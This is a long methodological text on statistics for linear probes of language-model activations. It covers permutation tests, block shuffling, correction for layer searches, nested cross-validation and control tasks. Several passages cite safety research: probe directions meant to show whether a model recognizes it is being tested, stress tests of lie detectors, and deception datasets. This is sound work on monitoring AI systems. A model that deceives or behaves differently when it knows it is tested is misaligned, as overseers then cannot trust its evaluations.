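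### What a small p-value establishes

The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the activations or, equivalently, that true and false statements have the same distribution of activations. Rejecting it shows that the activations predict the labels to some extent, but not which property of the statements makes this possible.

Suppose a dataset has 100 true and 100 false statements, and the word "not" occurs in 80 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. A probe that detects only "not" scores 80 percent. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to "not" as well as to everything else, so the null scores cluster around 50 percent and the probe passes the permutation test with the smallest possible p-value.

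A restricted shuffle can control for a rival explanation that the researcher has thought of. The researcher would shuffle labels among the 100 statements that contain "not", and separately among the 100 that don't. Every shuffled dataset then has the same 80–20 imbalance as the original, so the "not" detector scores about 80 percent on all of them and its p-value is close to 1. To pass, a probe would have to predict truth better than "not" does. But this shuffle controls only for "not", so a probe that relied on sentence length could still pass.

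A large p-value is ambiguous too. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, it can mean either that the data have no relation to the labels or that this type of classifier could not use the relation. If a linear probe fails the test, a nonlinear one might still pass.

The p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as the probe's accuracy, so it doesn't measure how good the probe is. Golland and Fischl trained a classifier to tell 50 people with Alzheimer's disease from 50 healthy people by the thickness of their cortex. With 40 training examples, its accuracy was 70 or 71 percent regardless of how many people they tested it on in each round, but the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test examples to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40.

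### Shuffling only some of the labels

Some analyses shuffle the training labels and score the resulting probes against the real test labels. Others keep the probe trained on real labels and shuffle only the test labels, which avoids refitting. In *Session V*, lecture slides on statistics for brain decoding, Hebart calls both methods invalid under cross-validation but does not explain why.

Ranking the observed score among the null scores is valid only if the same calculation produced them all, each time from a complete labelling of the dataset. Cross-validation uses every statement for both training and testing. If the researcher shuffles only the training labels, a statement may count as true when it helps to train one probe and as false when another probe classifies it, and no single labelling of the dataset could produce such a score. Shuffling only the test labels also removes the dependence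 between folds that widens the real distribution, so the null distribution comes out close to the binomial one and has the same faults.

With one fixed division into training and test sets, shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels gives a valid test. Shuffling the test labels shows whether the trained probe's answers are related to the truth of the test statements, much as the binomial test does. Shuffling the training labels shows whether those labels affected the score, but it can miss a strong effect. If truth is the largest source of variation among the activations, a probe trained on random labels will often line up with that variation, in either direction, and score near 90 or near 10 percent on the real test labels. A probe trained on the real labels that scores 92 percent would then not stand out from the null distribution. Shuffling the test labels as well removes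 these high scores from that distribution.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, obtained a wide null distribution of this sort for directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Earlier work had built such a direction from 204 questions by averaging the difference in activations between two versions of each question, and had scored it on 400 separate prompts. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each question's difference and scored the resulting direction on the same 400 prompts with their real labels, repeating this 200 times. Across four models and two prompt formats, these randomized directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the published scores. The two classes of test prompts differ so much in wording that a classifier given only the words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction can score well without having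 anything to do with testing. The published directions may still carry information about whether a model recognizes a test, but their scores are weak evidence of it.

### Shuffling features within a class

Ojala and Garriga's other test keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the numbers in the activations within each class. The researcher shuffles the first number of every activation among the true statements, then separately shuffles the second number, and so on, and repeats the procedure among the false statements. This preserves each number's relation to the label but breaks its relation to the other numbers. The null hypothesis is that the numbers in an activation are independent of one another within each class, and a small p-value means that the classifier uses the dependence between them.

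Suppose the first number is a truth signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise without the signal. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. Marks and Tegmark described this kind of cancellation in logistic regression. After the shuffle, each statement's two numbers contain unrelated noise, so the subtraction no longer works and accuracy falls. Accuracy can instead rise if many numbers carry the signal and all share the same noise, because the shuffle makes the noise independent and a probe can then average it away. A large p-value is therefore no evidence that the numbers are unrelated.

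For truth probes, this test could help explain why logistic regression outperforms difference-in-means on some dataset. It does not help distinguish truth from a property that resembles it, because a probe that detects the word "not" can exploit dependence between numbers just as well.

### When labels are not exchangeable

Permutation tests assume that labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping labels between statements would not change the joint distribution of the data. Labels on related statements often fail this condition. Hebart lists the belief that permutation tests have no assumptions as a common misunderstanding.

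A dataset might contain 200 statements, 20 from each of 10 templates, with five templates yielding only true statements and five only false ones. Deception datasets can have this form if each scenario is honest or deceptive throughout. A careful researcher trains on eight templates and tests on the other two, in rotation. Statements from one template have similar activations, so a probe that doesn't detect truth will still tend to classify all 20 the same way, and get them all right or all wrong. Its overall accuracy therefore varies like the fraction of heads in 10 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

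Free shuffling hides this because it gives each template about ten true and ten false labels, so a probe that gives the same answer for a whole template gets about half of them right in every shuffle. The null scores gather around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the real probe classifies eight of the ten templates correctly, its 80 percent accuracy looks like 8.5 standard deviations above chance. But the probability of getting at least eight of ten templates right by tossing a coin for each is 56/1,024, or 0.055, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

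The remedy is to shuffle labels by template, so that all 20 statements from a template get the same label. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten templates count as true. Reversing every label also reverses the probe and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the 252 labelings yield at most 126 different scores, and p cannot fall below 1/126, or about 0.008. Adding templates would lower this limit, but writing 200 statements per template instead of 20 would not.

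Block shuffling also detects a worse design, a random split of the statements that puts every template in both the training and the test set. The probe can then score 100 percent by recognizing the templates. Free shuffling gives this result the smallest possible p-value, but shuffling whole templates gives a p-value of 1, because a probe can memorize any assignment of labels to ten templates and so scores 100 percent on every shuffle.

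If each template has ten true and ten false statements, the researcher should shuffle labels within templates. Shuffling across all templates would create imbalances, such as 13 true and 7 false in one template, that the real design rules out and a probe could pick up. These imbalances tend to make the null distribution too wide, so the test would miss real effects.

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem with scanner runs, the separate stretches of a recording session. Hebart warns against shuffling labels across runs when measurements within a run depend on one another. Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, use the term "chunk" for data that must stay together in cross-validation. Truth-probe researchers who keep certain statements together when splitting the data should respect the same groups when shuffling labels.

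When a dataset pairs each statement with its negation, a permutation test should shuffle labels only within pairs, swapping each pair's two labels with probability one half. In a dataset of 100 statements, half of them true, and their negations, exactly one member of each pair is true. Shuffling all 200 labels freely would give about half the pairs two equal labels, which could never occur in the real data.

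The effect of shuffling labels freely, instead of swapping them within pairs, depends on the probe. Suppose the test set has 100 pairs, each a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives opposite answers to the two gets both right or both wrong, so it gives only 100 independent answers. The standard deviation of its score under the null is 5 points, but free shuffling gives 3.5. A score of 58 percent therefore has a p-value of about 0.014 under free shuffling and 0.067 under pair swapping. A probe that reacts only to the topic gives both members of a pair the same answer and always scores 50 percent, so free shuffling makes the null distribution too wide. In Marks and Tegmark's cities and neg_cities datasets, each city appears in four statements, one true and one false in each dataset, so the researcher should reverse all four labels or none.

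Recent datasets often have such blocks. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it or contains conflicting answers. They built three versions of each of 2,391 questions, one for each label, and sensibly kept all versions of a question in the same data split. But they calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 1,435 test items individually, although these come from fewer than 500 questions. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for comparing models that differ by one or two points. A permutation test for this design would shuffle the three labels within each question. It would be very unlikely to undermine the main result, an accuracy of up to 91 percent where guessing gives 33.

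### Prompts and topics as samples

Blocks matter even without a permutation test, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about statements in general but have sampled only a few kinds. Psycholinguists have known about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experiment may show a reliable difference for the words it used, but generalizing to other words requires treating those words as a sample with its own sampling error.

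Noël measured how much a probe direction depends on the prompts used to build it. The experiment combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting ordinary use, giving 36 pairs of prompts around identical task texts. Each pair was used to build a direction in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Previous studies had disagreed about whether larger models recognize tests better. Here, the score rose with model size for 21 of the prompt pairs and fell for the other 15, and the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. More test items could not have settled the disagreement, because the variance from models reacting differently to different prompts was 13 times as large as the variance from models reacting differently to different items.

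The 36 prompt pairs are not independent samples either, since each wording occurs in six of them. When Noël ignored this overlap, the estimated reliability of a ranking of the models rose from 0.26 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. A permutation test over these prompts would have to move each wording together with all six of its pairs.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict, for example, whether a character in a story acted intentionally. Its controlled stories come from 11 templates covering eight types of scenario, and it always tests the probes on a type absent from their training data. This is a good precaution because it keeps familiar plots from raising the score. But the reported score is an average over the eight types, so its uncertainty as a prediction for a ninth depends mostly on the number of types, however many questions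 each contains.

### Group tests and what counts as a subject

Neuroscientists usually want to generalize from the people they scanned to people in general. They often calculate a decoding accuracy for each person and use a t-test to check whether the average exceeds chance. Lai and colleagues used a variant in which they subtracted the mean of each of their 23 participants' null distributions from that participant's real accuracy, then tested whether the average difference was zero. None of the effects remained significant after correction for the 24 conditions they tested.

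Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) argue that such a t-test doesn't support a conclusion about the population. When researchers test a difference in brain activity, some people can have a positive difference and others a negative one, so the average can be zero even when individuals have real effects. A person's true decoding accuracy, however, cannot be below chance, because a classifier trained on that person's data either finds information or doesn't. The true average can therefore equal chance only if nobody's data contain any information, and rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one person's data contain some.

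Stelzer and colleagues introduced a two-step permutation test for group results in 2013. The researcher first shuffles the labels many times within each person to get a pool of null accuracies for that person. The researcher then draws one accuracy from each pool, averages them to get one null score for the group, and repeats this thousands of times to build a null distribution. According to Hebart, this works even if the analysis procedure biases individual accuracies, but it takes far more computation than a t-test. The null hypothesis is still that no person's data contain information about the labels.

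To show that an effect is typical, researchers can test its prevalence, the share of the population that has it. A simple test counts the significant individual results. Suppose at most half of all people have the effect. Someone with the effect gets a significant result with a probability of at most 1, and someone without it with a probability of 0.05, so a randomly chosen person gets one with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The probability that all five people in a sample get significant results is then at most 0.525⁵, or 0.04. Five significant results out of five, or nine out of ten, therefore support the claim that a majority have the effect, but eight out of ten do not, because the probability of at least eight could be as high as 0.075 if only half had it.

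The unit that corresponds to a person depends on the claim. For a claim about a single model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sampled units are statements, topics and prompts, because the claim doesn't extend to other models. Running the model again on the same statements adds no information, since the activations are the same apart from small numerical differences. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model, and few studies have many independent ones. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 come from one developer and share much of their design and training, so they are more like related samples than independent ones. Models trained with the same recipe from different random starting points would be more like repeated samples, but they would represent only that recipe.

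A t-test can also treat topics as subjects, and the objection of Allefeld and colleagues is weaker in that case. If a researcher trains a fixed probe on one topic and tests it on twelve others, its true accuracy on a topic can be far below 50 percent. Marks and Tegmark's probe, for example, scored 7 percent on smaller_than. Accuracy can therefore average 50 percent even when the probe strongly predicts the labels on every topic, and a t-test across topics does test whether transfer succeeds on average.

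### Accuracy as a test statistic

A permutation test works with any score, and accuracy is often a poor choice for detecting an effect. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, simulated two groups averaging 20 examples each, with 23 measurements per example, and shifted the mean of one group. They used shuffled labels to test both the cross-validated and training accuracy of linear classifiers and statistics that measure the difference between the groups directly, such as Hotelling's T², which generalizes the t-test to many measurements. The direct statistics detected the shift more often, most clearly for medium-sized shifts, and results were similar with ten times as many examples and measurements. Their advantage was smaller with heavy-tailed noise.

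A permutation test that uses cross-validated accuracy may miss a weak effect. With 40 examples, accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 points, and it counts a statement just above the threshold as much as one far above it. Cross-validation may also contribute, because it trains each classifier on only part of the data. Both AUROC and the average difference in score between true and false held-out statements avoid the threshold, so they may detect an effect that accuracy misses.

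In principle, a permutation test can use a biased score, because the null scores from shuffled labels have the same bias. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore included accuracy on the training data among their statistics. Training accuracy would be useless for a truth probe with many more weights than training statements, because such a probe fits almost any labelling perfectly. Nearly all the shuffled scores would then tie the real one, and p would be close to 1.

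Other researchers have found that accuracy tests work better, for example with tree classifiers when only a few measurements differ, or with neural networks when there are few measurements and many examples. Truth-probe researchers also have reason to keep accuracy because they often want to evaluate a particular probe, perhaps on new topics, and a test of whether two groups of activations differ doesn't provide one. Extra power also helps little when the null hypothesis is already implausible. True and false statements contain different words, so with enough data a sensitive test will nearly always find some difference between their activations.

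### Shuffled labels in recent probe papers

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) reports a full permutation test, though not for truth. The labels place 636 short sentences on a scale from despair to a sense of unity. Zhao shuffled them 200 times and each time repeated the training and testing over the same 20 splits, for four sentence-embedding models and one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. No shuffled score reached the real one, so every test has the same p-value, 1/201, or about 0.005. The p-values therefore can't be used to rank the models, although the scores for predicting the sentences' category ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. Zhao had also chosen the Qwen layer in an earlier search using the same labels, and the shuffles didn't repeat that search.

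Noël reports that the classifier that sees only the words of the prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.515 over 20 label shuffles, with a spread of 0.046. With the real labels it scored 0.993, which is above the shuffled mean by about ten times the spread. Twenty shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, but with a gap this large a formal test would add little.

A permutation test needs the spread of the shuffled scores as well as their mean. Suppose a probe scores 60 percent and the shuffled probes average 50.2. If the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the result is very unlikely to be luck. But if related statements raise the standard deviation to 8 points, shuffled probes would score that high about one time in nine. A single shuffled run is also not enough, because it gives no estimate of the spread.

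The mean can still reveal whether label information leaked into the evaluation. If it is not close to 50 percent, the researcher should look for a mistake rather than treat the mean as a new chance level, a misuse of shuffling that Hebart also warns against. Leave-one-out cross-validation, for example, would produce a shuffled AUROC far below 0.5, as in the experiments of Austin and colleagues. Another common mistake is to pick the 20 numbers in the activation that correlate best with the labels across all 200 statements before cross-validating. The test labels then influence the choice, so the shuffled mean will be far above 50 percent if the researcher shuffles before picking the numbers. Shuffling afterwards gives a mean of 50 percent and conceals the mistake.

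Shuffling labels freely does not reveal when a probe's score is inflated by statements that occur in both the training and the test set. The probe can memorize the label of such a statement, but free shuffling gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the mean score across shuffles stays at 50 percent. To reproduce the inflated score, the shuffle would have to give both copies the same label.

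## Searching over layers, positions and settings

In the running example, the p-value of 0.0033 for 64 correct answers holds only for a layer chosen in advance. The researcher reported the best of 32 layers and so had 32 chances of a lucky score. If the layers' scores were independent, the probability that at least one of them reached 64 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0033)³² ≈ 0.10,

so about one such search in ten would do this well with nothing to find.

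Scores at different layers are not independent. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to misclassify the same statements. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the search would offer no extra chances and p would stay at 0.0033. The real p lies between 0.0033 and 0.10, and would be 0.026, for example, if the 32 layers behaved like 8 independent ones.

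### How much a search adds

Any choice made on the test data has the same effect. With 32 layers, three token positions, two types of probe and five regularization strengths, a researcher can try 960 combinations in an afternoon. The table shows the accuracy to expect from the best of several independent probes that are all guessing:

| Combinations tried | 100 test statements | 1,000 test statements |
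|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 32 | 60% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of combinations and shrinks with the size of the test set. A search over the 1,024 attention heads of LLaMA-7B could produce 66 percent accuracy by chance on 100 statements, but hardly more than 55 percent on 1,000.

A search also inflates the scores of probes that work. If ten layers are about equally good, the winner is mostly the one with the luckiest test result, and its score will tend to fall on new statements. The inflation is small when one layer is far better than the rest, because that layer would have won anyway. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect in models of electrical brain recordings, using 36 combinations of model, dataset and initialization. Choosing the layer on validation data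 instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output.

### The salmon and the scrambled sessions

The best-known example of an uncorrected search is a scan of a dead salmon, reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). Bennett and colleagues tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between periods when the fish was shown photographs and periods of rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity, while about eight would pass by chance on average. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed threshold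 of 0.25.

Researchers at the time often relied on a strict significance threshold, such as p < 0.001, and a minimum cluster size. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues objected that the same cutoff cannot be right for both 15,000 voxels and 45,000. They also found that 193 of the 260 brain-imaging articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. The problem also arises in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows uncorrected tests finding "significant" correlations with sentiment in a network with random weights.

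The salmon study repeated one test at thousands of locations. Varoquaux instead tried many reasonable analyses on the same data, which came from a person who had looked at faces and places in a scanner over 12 sessions. He swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no classifier should do better than 50 percent. The analyses combined two standard classifiers with different amounts of spatial smoothing and different numbers of selected voxels, for a total of almost 50 pipelines.

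With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44 and 52 percent. The best score rose to 57 percent with six sessions and 71 percent with four. Each pipeline was a standard choice that a researcher could have defended in a paper. The average over pipelines also varied between subsets of sessions, so much of the chance variation was common to the pipelines. If several related probes all score well on one small dataset, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they have found something.

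### Choosing on separate data

The simplest remedy is to make every choice using statements that are not used for the final score. *The random analyst* (2026) explains in general terms why this works. The choice still depends on data, but the chance patterns that favoured one layer in the selection data are unrelated to those in a fresh test set. The final score therefore has the same distribution as if the researcher had fixed the layer in advance, and the binomial test is valid again.

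Choosing the layer on separate statements leaves fewer for the test. Suppose the researcher in the running example uses 50 of the 100 held-out statements to choose the layer and the other 50 to test it. The probe must then get 64 percent correct, instead of 59, to be significant at the 5 percent level. A probe with a true accuracy of 64 percent would reach significance only 56 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent on all 100 statements. The researcher may also choose the wrong layer. If the other 31 layers contain no information about truth and their scores are independent, the highest of those scores on the 50 selection statements will average about 64 percent, so the one informative layer will be chosen only about half the time.

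A probe's layer can be chosen without using the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares difference-in-means probes at 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set. It keeps paired examples in the same fold and takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) picks a layer on a validation split, then adds that split to the training data for the final classifier so that no training examples are lost to validation.

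Choosing a layer or setting on separate data keeps a lucky choice from inflating the test score, but the choice may still be a poor one, especially when the selection data differ from the test data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect conflicts between a text and a model's memory, then applied them unchanged to a different task. Layer 20 did better than layer 28 on held-out data from the training task (88 versus 82 percent accuracy) but much worse on a controlled comparison in the new task (AUROC of 0.63 versus 0.98).

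*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had a similar difficulty with two of its ten probes. Its validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, where the probes barely separated the classes in most evaluations. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen by a different rule based on role-play, and the appendix reports the results for the early layers. Reporting both is right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the change was a sensible fix or a second search over layers.

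When examples are scarce, researchers may skip selection entirely. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses no validation set for its main results, arguing that someone with only a few examples of misbehaviour needs all of them for training. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* found that sensible default settings can work better than tuning. Fixing the analysis in advance also removes the need to correct for a search. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw a benchmark during training, tests a single pre-registered statistic and so makes no correction across layers.

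### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation extends this separation to datasets that are too small to divide once and for all. With 200 statements and 32 layers, it works as follows:

1. Divide the statements into five outer folds of 40 and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other 160 for every layer, and pick the layer with the best average.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all 160 statements and test it on the 40 set aside.
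4. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five test scores.

Each probe is tested only on statements that played no part in choosing its layer. The procedure takes 805 fits, compared with 160 to cross-validate each layer once, but this is still little computation for linear probes. The chosen layer may differ across the five rounds, so the result estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than the accuracy of any particular layer.

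*Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate* (Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix, 2011) cites work on gene-expression data in which picking the best of several classification methods gave an error rate as low as 30 percent, or an apparent accuracy of 70 percent, after the labels had been shuffled. Nested cross-validation removes this bias, but the paper notes that each inner round trains on fewer examples, that the estimates vary a lot, and that the "corrected" error can even fall outside the range of the individual methods' uncorrected errors.

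Bernau and colleagues propose averaging the ordinary error rates of all candidates, with each weighted by the estimated probability that it would come out best:

corrected error = P(1 wins) × error₁ + … + P(K wins) × error_K.

If three layers have errors of 40, 42 and 50 percent and would be selected with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the corrected error is the weighted average, 41.2 percent. This method avoids the inner loop and keeps the corrected error within the range of the original errors.

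Nested cross-validation estimates accuracy but does not produce a p-value. The binomial formula is not valid for it, just as it is not valid for ordinary cross-validation, and a permutation test has to rerun both loops for every shuffle of the labels.

### Bonferroni and false-discovery-rate correction

A researcher who has already tested every layer can correct the p-values instead. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In the running example, 32 × 0.0033 gives 0.106, so the result is no longer significant. The correction limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of one or more false positives across all the tests, whether or not the tests are independent. When layers are strongly correlated, it overcorrects, because there are effectively fewer than 32 independent tests. Bennett and colleagues made the same point about neighbouring voxels.

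Holm's variant of the Bonferroni correction is never less powerful than the original. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it across its probing set-ups and requires a minimum effect size, so that a tiny but reliable difference does not count as success. Yen applied it to 21 layers, which raised one layer's p-value from 0.046 to 0.93.

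Both corrections need very small p-values, which a small number of shuffles cannot produce. With 100 shuffles, Yen's smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01. Multiplying that by the 21 layers gives 0.21, so no layer could have been significant even with a perfect probe. For 32 layers, a researcher needs at least 639 shuffles before a Bonferroni-corrected result can reach 0.05.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep it at 5 percent with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. Suppose 16 of 32 layers have a p-value of 0.02 and the others are much higher. None of the layers is significant under Bonferroni, because 32 × 0.02 = 0.64, which is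 above 0.05. The 16 layers are all significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because 0.02 is below 0.05 × 16/32 = 0.025.

This extra power suits a study that maps where in a network truth can be decoded and can tolerate a few wrong layers. It is less suitable for a claim that rests on one best layer, because the method limits the proportion of errors in a list but guarantees nothing about any single entry.

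### The max-statistic permutation test

The max-statistic test adapts the permutation test to a search, and it uses the actual correlation between layers instead of assuming the worst. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) popularized the approach for brain scans. For a truth probe, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the whole search with the real labels and record the best score.
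2. Shuffle the labels once and use that same shuffled set at every layer, position and setting.
3. Run the whole search again and record only its best score, wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then compare the real best score with these shuffled best scores and calculate p in the usual way.

If 49 of 999 shuffled searches in the running example found a layer with at least 64 correct answers, p would be 50/1,000, or 0.05. Every layer gets the same shuffled labels, so neighbouring layers still tend to succeed and fail together. When the layers are nearly identical, the shuffled maximum is hardly higher than a single layer's shuffled score, and the test loses little power.

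A common mistake is to pick the best layer using the real labels and then run shuffles only at that layer. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains the problem for voxels. Some other voxel could always have had a higher value, and only a distribution of maxima accounts for that possibility. Recording the highest score across layers from each shuffle also lets the researcher test every layer at once. Any layer whose real score exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima is significant, with a familywise error rate of 5 percent.

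Suppose only one of the 32 layers contains information, and its probe has a true accuracy of 64 percent. The table compares the chance of detecting it on the 100 held-out statements:

| Procedure | Correct answers needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer fixed in advance | 59 | 87% |
| Max-statistic, if layers behave like 8 independent ones | 63 | 62% |
| Bonferroni for 32 layers | 66 | 38% |

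The max-statistic test also needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni, since 19 are enough in principle for p = 0.05, but it requires more fits than testing a single layer. *Excess Separability* notes that 1,000 shuffles with 25 layers and five folds would require 125,000 probes if each were trained from scratch. Retraining is unnecessary for probes whose predictions are a linear function of the training labels, which includes ridge regression but not logistic regression. For these probes, the researcher can compute one matrix per layer and fold and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels, which takes seconds on a laptop.

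The scores at different layers should be on a comparable scale, or the noisiest layer will dominate the maximum. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic traits, therefore scored each of 32 layers with a t-statistic, the average effect divided by its standard error. In three cases, the layer with the largest average effect failed the corrected test while a layer with a smaller, steadier effect passed. In one of these, layer 7 failed with an average effect of 0.0030 and layer 1 passed with 0.0010.

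*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applies the test to truth, scanning 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its smallest dataset has 45 pairs of true and false sentences. It randomly swapped labels within these pairs 200 times, reran the scan after each shuffle and kept the best held-out AUROC. These best scores averaged 0.588, and 5 percent of them exceeded 0.664. The real score of 0.938 was higher than all of them. On a harder set of 250 pairs, the real score was only 0.638, but no shuffled search reached it. A score of 0.638 would not have been significant on the 45 pairs, so each dataset needs its own best-layer null.

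Even if this test gives a significant result, the reported score is still too high, because the best layer was chosen using the same data that its score was measured on. Bennett and colleagues point out that correcting for multiple comparisons controls false positives but doesn't remove this inflation. To find out how well the best layer's probe will work, a researcher needs to test it on new statements or use nested cross-validation.

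### A best-layer result and its null in medical question answering

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They used four language models and four writing styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. For each combination, they tested a probe at every second layer and reported the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out facts. They then trained probes on shuffled labels as a check.

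The scores with real labels, from 0.71 to 0.77, come from the best layer, so they should be compared with the best layer of the shuffled probes. In their main text, Mishra and colleagues instead cite the shuffled probes' average AUROC over all layers, 0.488, as evidence that the probe detects correctness. That average leaves out the effect of choosing the best layer. The appendix reports the best shuffled layer for each of the 16 combinations, with scores between 0.497 and 0.622 and an average of 0.557. The typical margin over the null is therefore about 0.18 instead of 0.25, which is still large enough to support the main finding.

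The margin is much smaller for clinical notes. On held-out facts in that style, the four models' best layers scored between 0.61 and 0.68 with real labels, while the best layers with shuffled labels scored between 0.55 and 0.61. Mishra and colleagues give one shuffled-label value per combination, but calculating a p-value would require the spread of best-layer scores over many shuffles.

They also show that the rule for selecting a layer affects the size of the loss. When they picked the best layer separately for each style, probes trained on textbook prose lost an average of 0.095 AUROC in the other three styles. When they picked one layer per model using textbook prose alone, the loss was 0.160. The difference may partly reflect different layers suiting different styles, and is probably partly luck on the test facts. Both losses are smaller than the 0.21 that the probes lost on a different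 exam dataset, so the paper's ranking of the two effects holds under either rule.

### Selection that happens earlier

A permutation test can repeat only the choices that the researcher knows about and includes in the code. Suppose someone tries a supervised probe on 20 datasets, keeps the ones where it scores well, and then tests a new unsupervised method on those. If none of the datasets contained any signal and each had 100 test statements, there would still be a 60 percent chance that the probe would score at least 59 percent on one or more of them. If the new method uses the same activations and test statements, it is likely to benefit from the same chance patterns that got the dataset selected. Shuffling labels only in the selected datasets won't detect this, because it doesn't repeat the screening.

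Even when the supervised probe's success is real, the screening limits the claim to datasets where truth was already known to be easy to decode, so the new method's average score is little evidence about datasets in general. Screening items by whether a model can answer them correctly also narrows the claim. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps a pair of statements in its sycophancy dataset only if a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, judges both correctly, and its truth dataset uses the same facts. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* keeps only questions that the tested model can answer correctly, because its probes are meant to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance. This is a good reason to screen, but it limits the results to facts the model can state correctly.

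Earlier selection can also favour one method over another. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared several probes on school mathematics problems, all at the layer where contrast-consistent search did best on the unmodified problems. This favours that method on the unmodified problems and may exaggerate its decline on modified ones. More broadly, they argue that standard benchmarks tend to have balanced labels, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. When they built datasets without these properties, no method they tried did reliably well.

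*Readable, Faithful, Used* shows how to report an earlier choice. A sweep that first drew attention to layer 1 included one of the pairs of traits later tested there. The paper therefore warns that the p-value of 0.016 for that pair is not free of selection, and treats the special role of early layers as a hypothesis to test in other models. If a filter used the labels, a researcher can go beyond reporting it by rerunning it on every shuffle of the labels, or by applying it to one set of statements and testing the probe on another.

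## Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A truth probe can pass a permutation test, even one that corrects for every layer tried, by memorizing which label usually goes with which item. If most training statements about Lagos are true, the probe can learn to answer "true" whenever it detects Lagos, and this will also help on test statements about Lagos. A control task measures how well a probe can do by memorization alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes of grammar, and it needs some changes before it is useful for truth probes.

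### Random labels that stay with the word

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means giving each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The control task keeps the sentences and activations but replaces the tags:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, in proportion to how common each tag is in the real data.
2. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs, whatever its role in the sentence.
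3. Train the same kind of probe on these tags and test it on new sentences.

If the draw makes "run" an adverb, it is an adverb in every training and test sentence. No language model could have learned this rule, because the rule did not exist until the researcher drew the tags. The probe can learn it only by detecting which word an activation belongs to and memorizing that word's tag. A perfect memorizer would be right about every test word that occurred in training and would have to guess the rest. Hewitt and Liang then define

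selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with high selectivity predicts the real tags well but memorizes arbitrary ones poorly, so memorization is a less likely explanation of its score.

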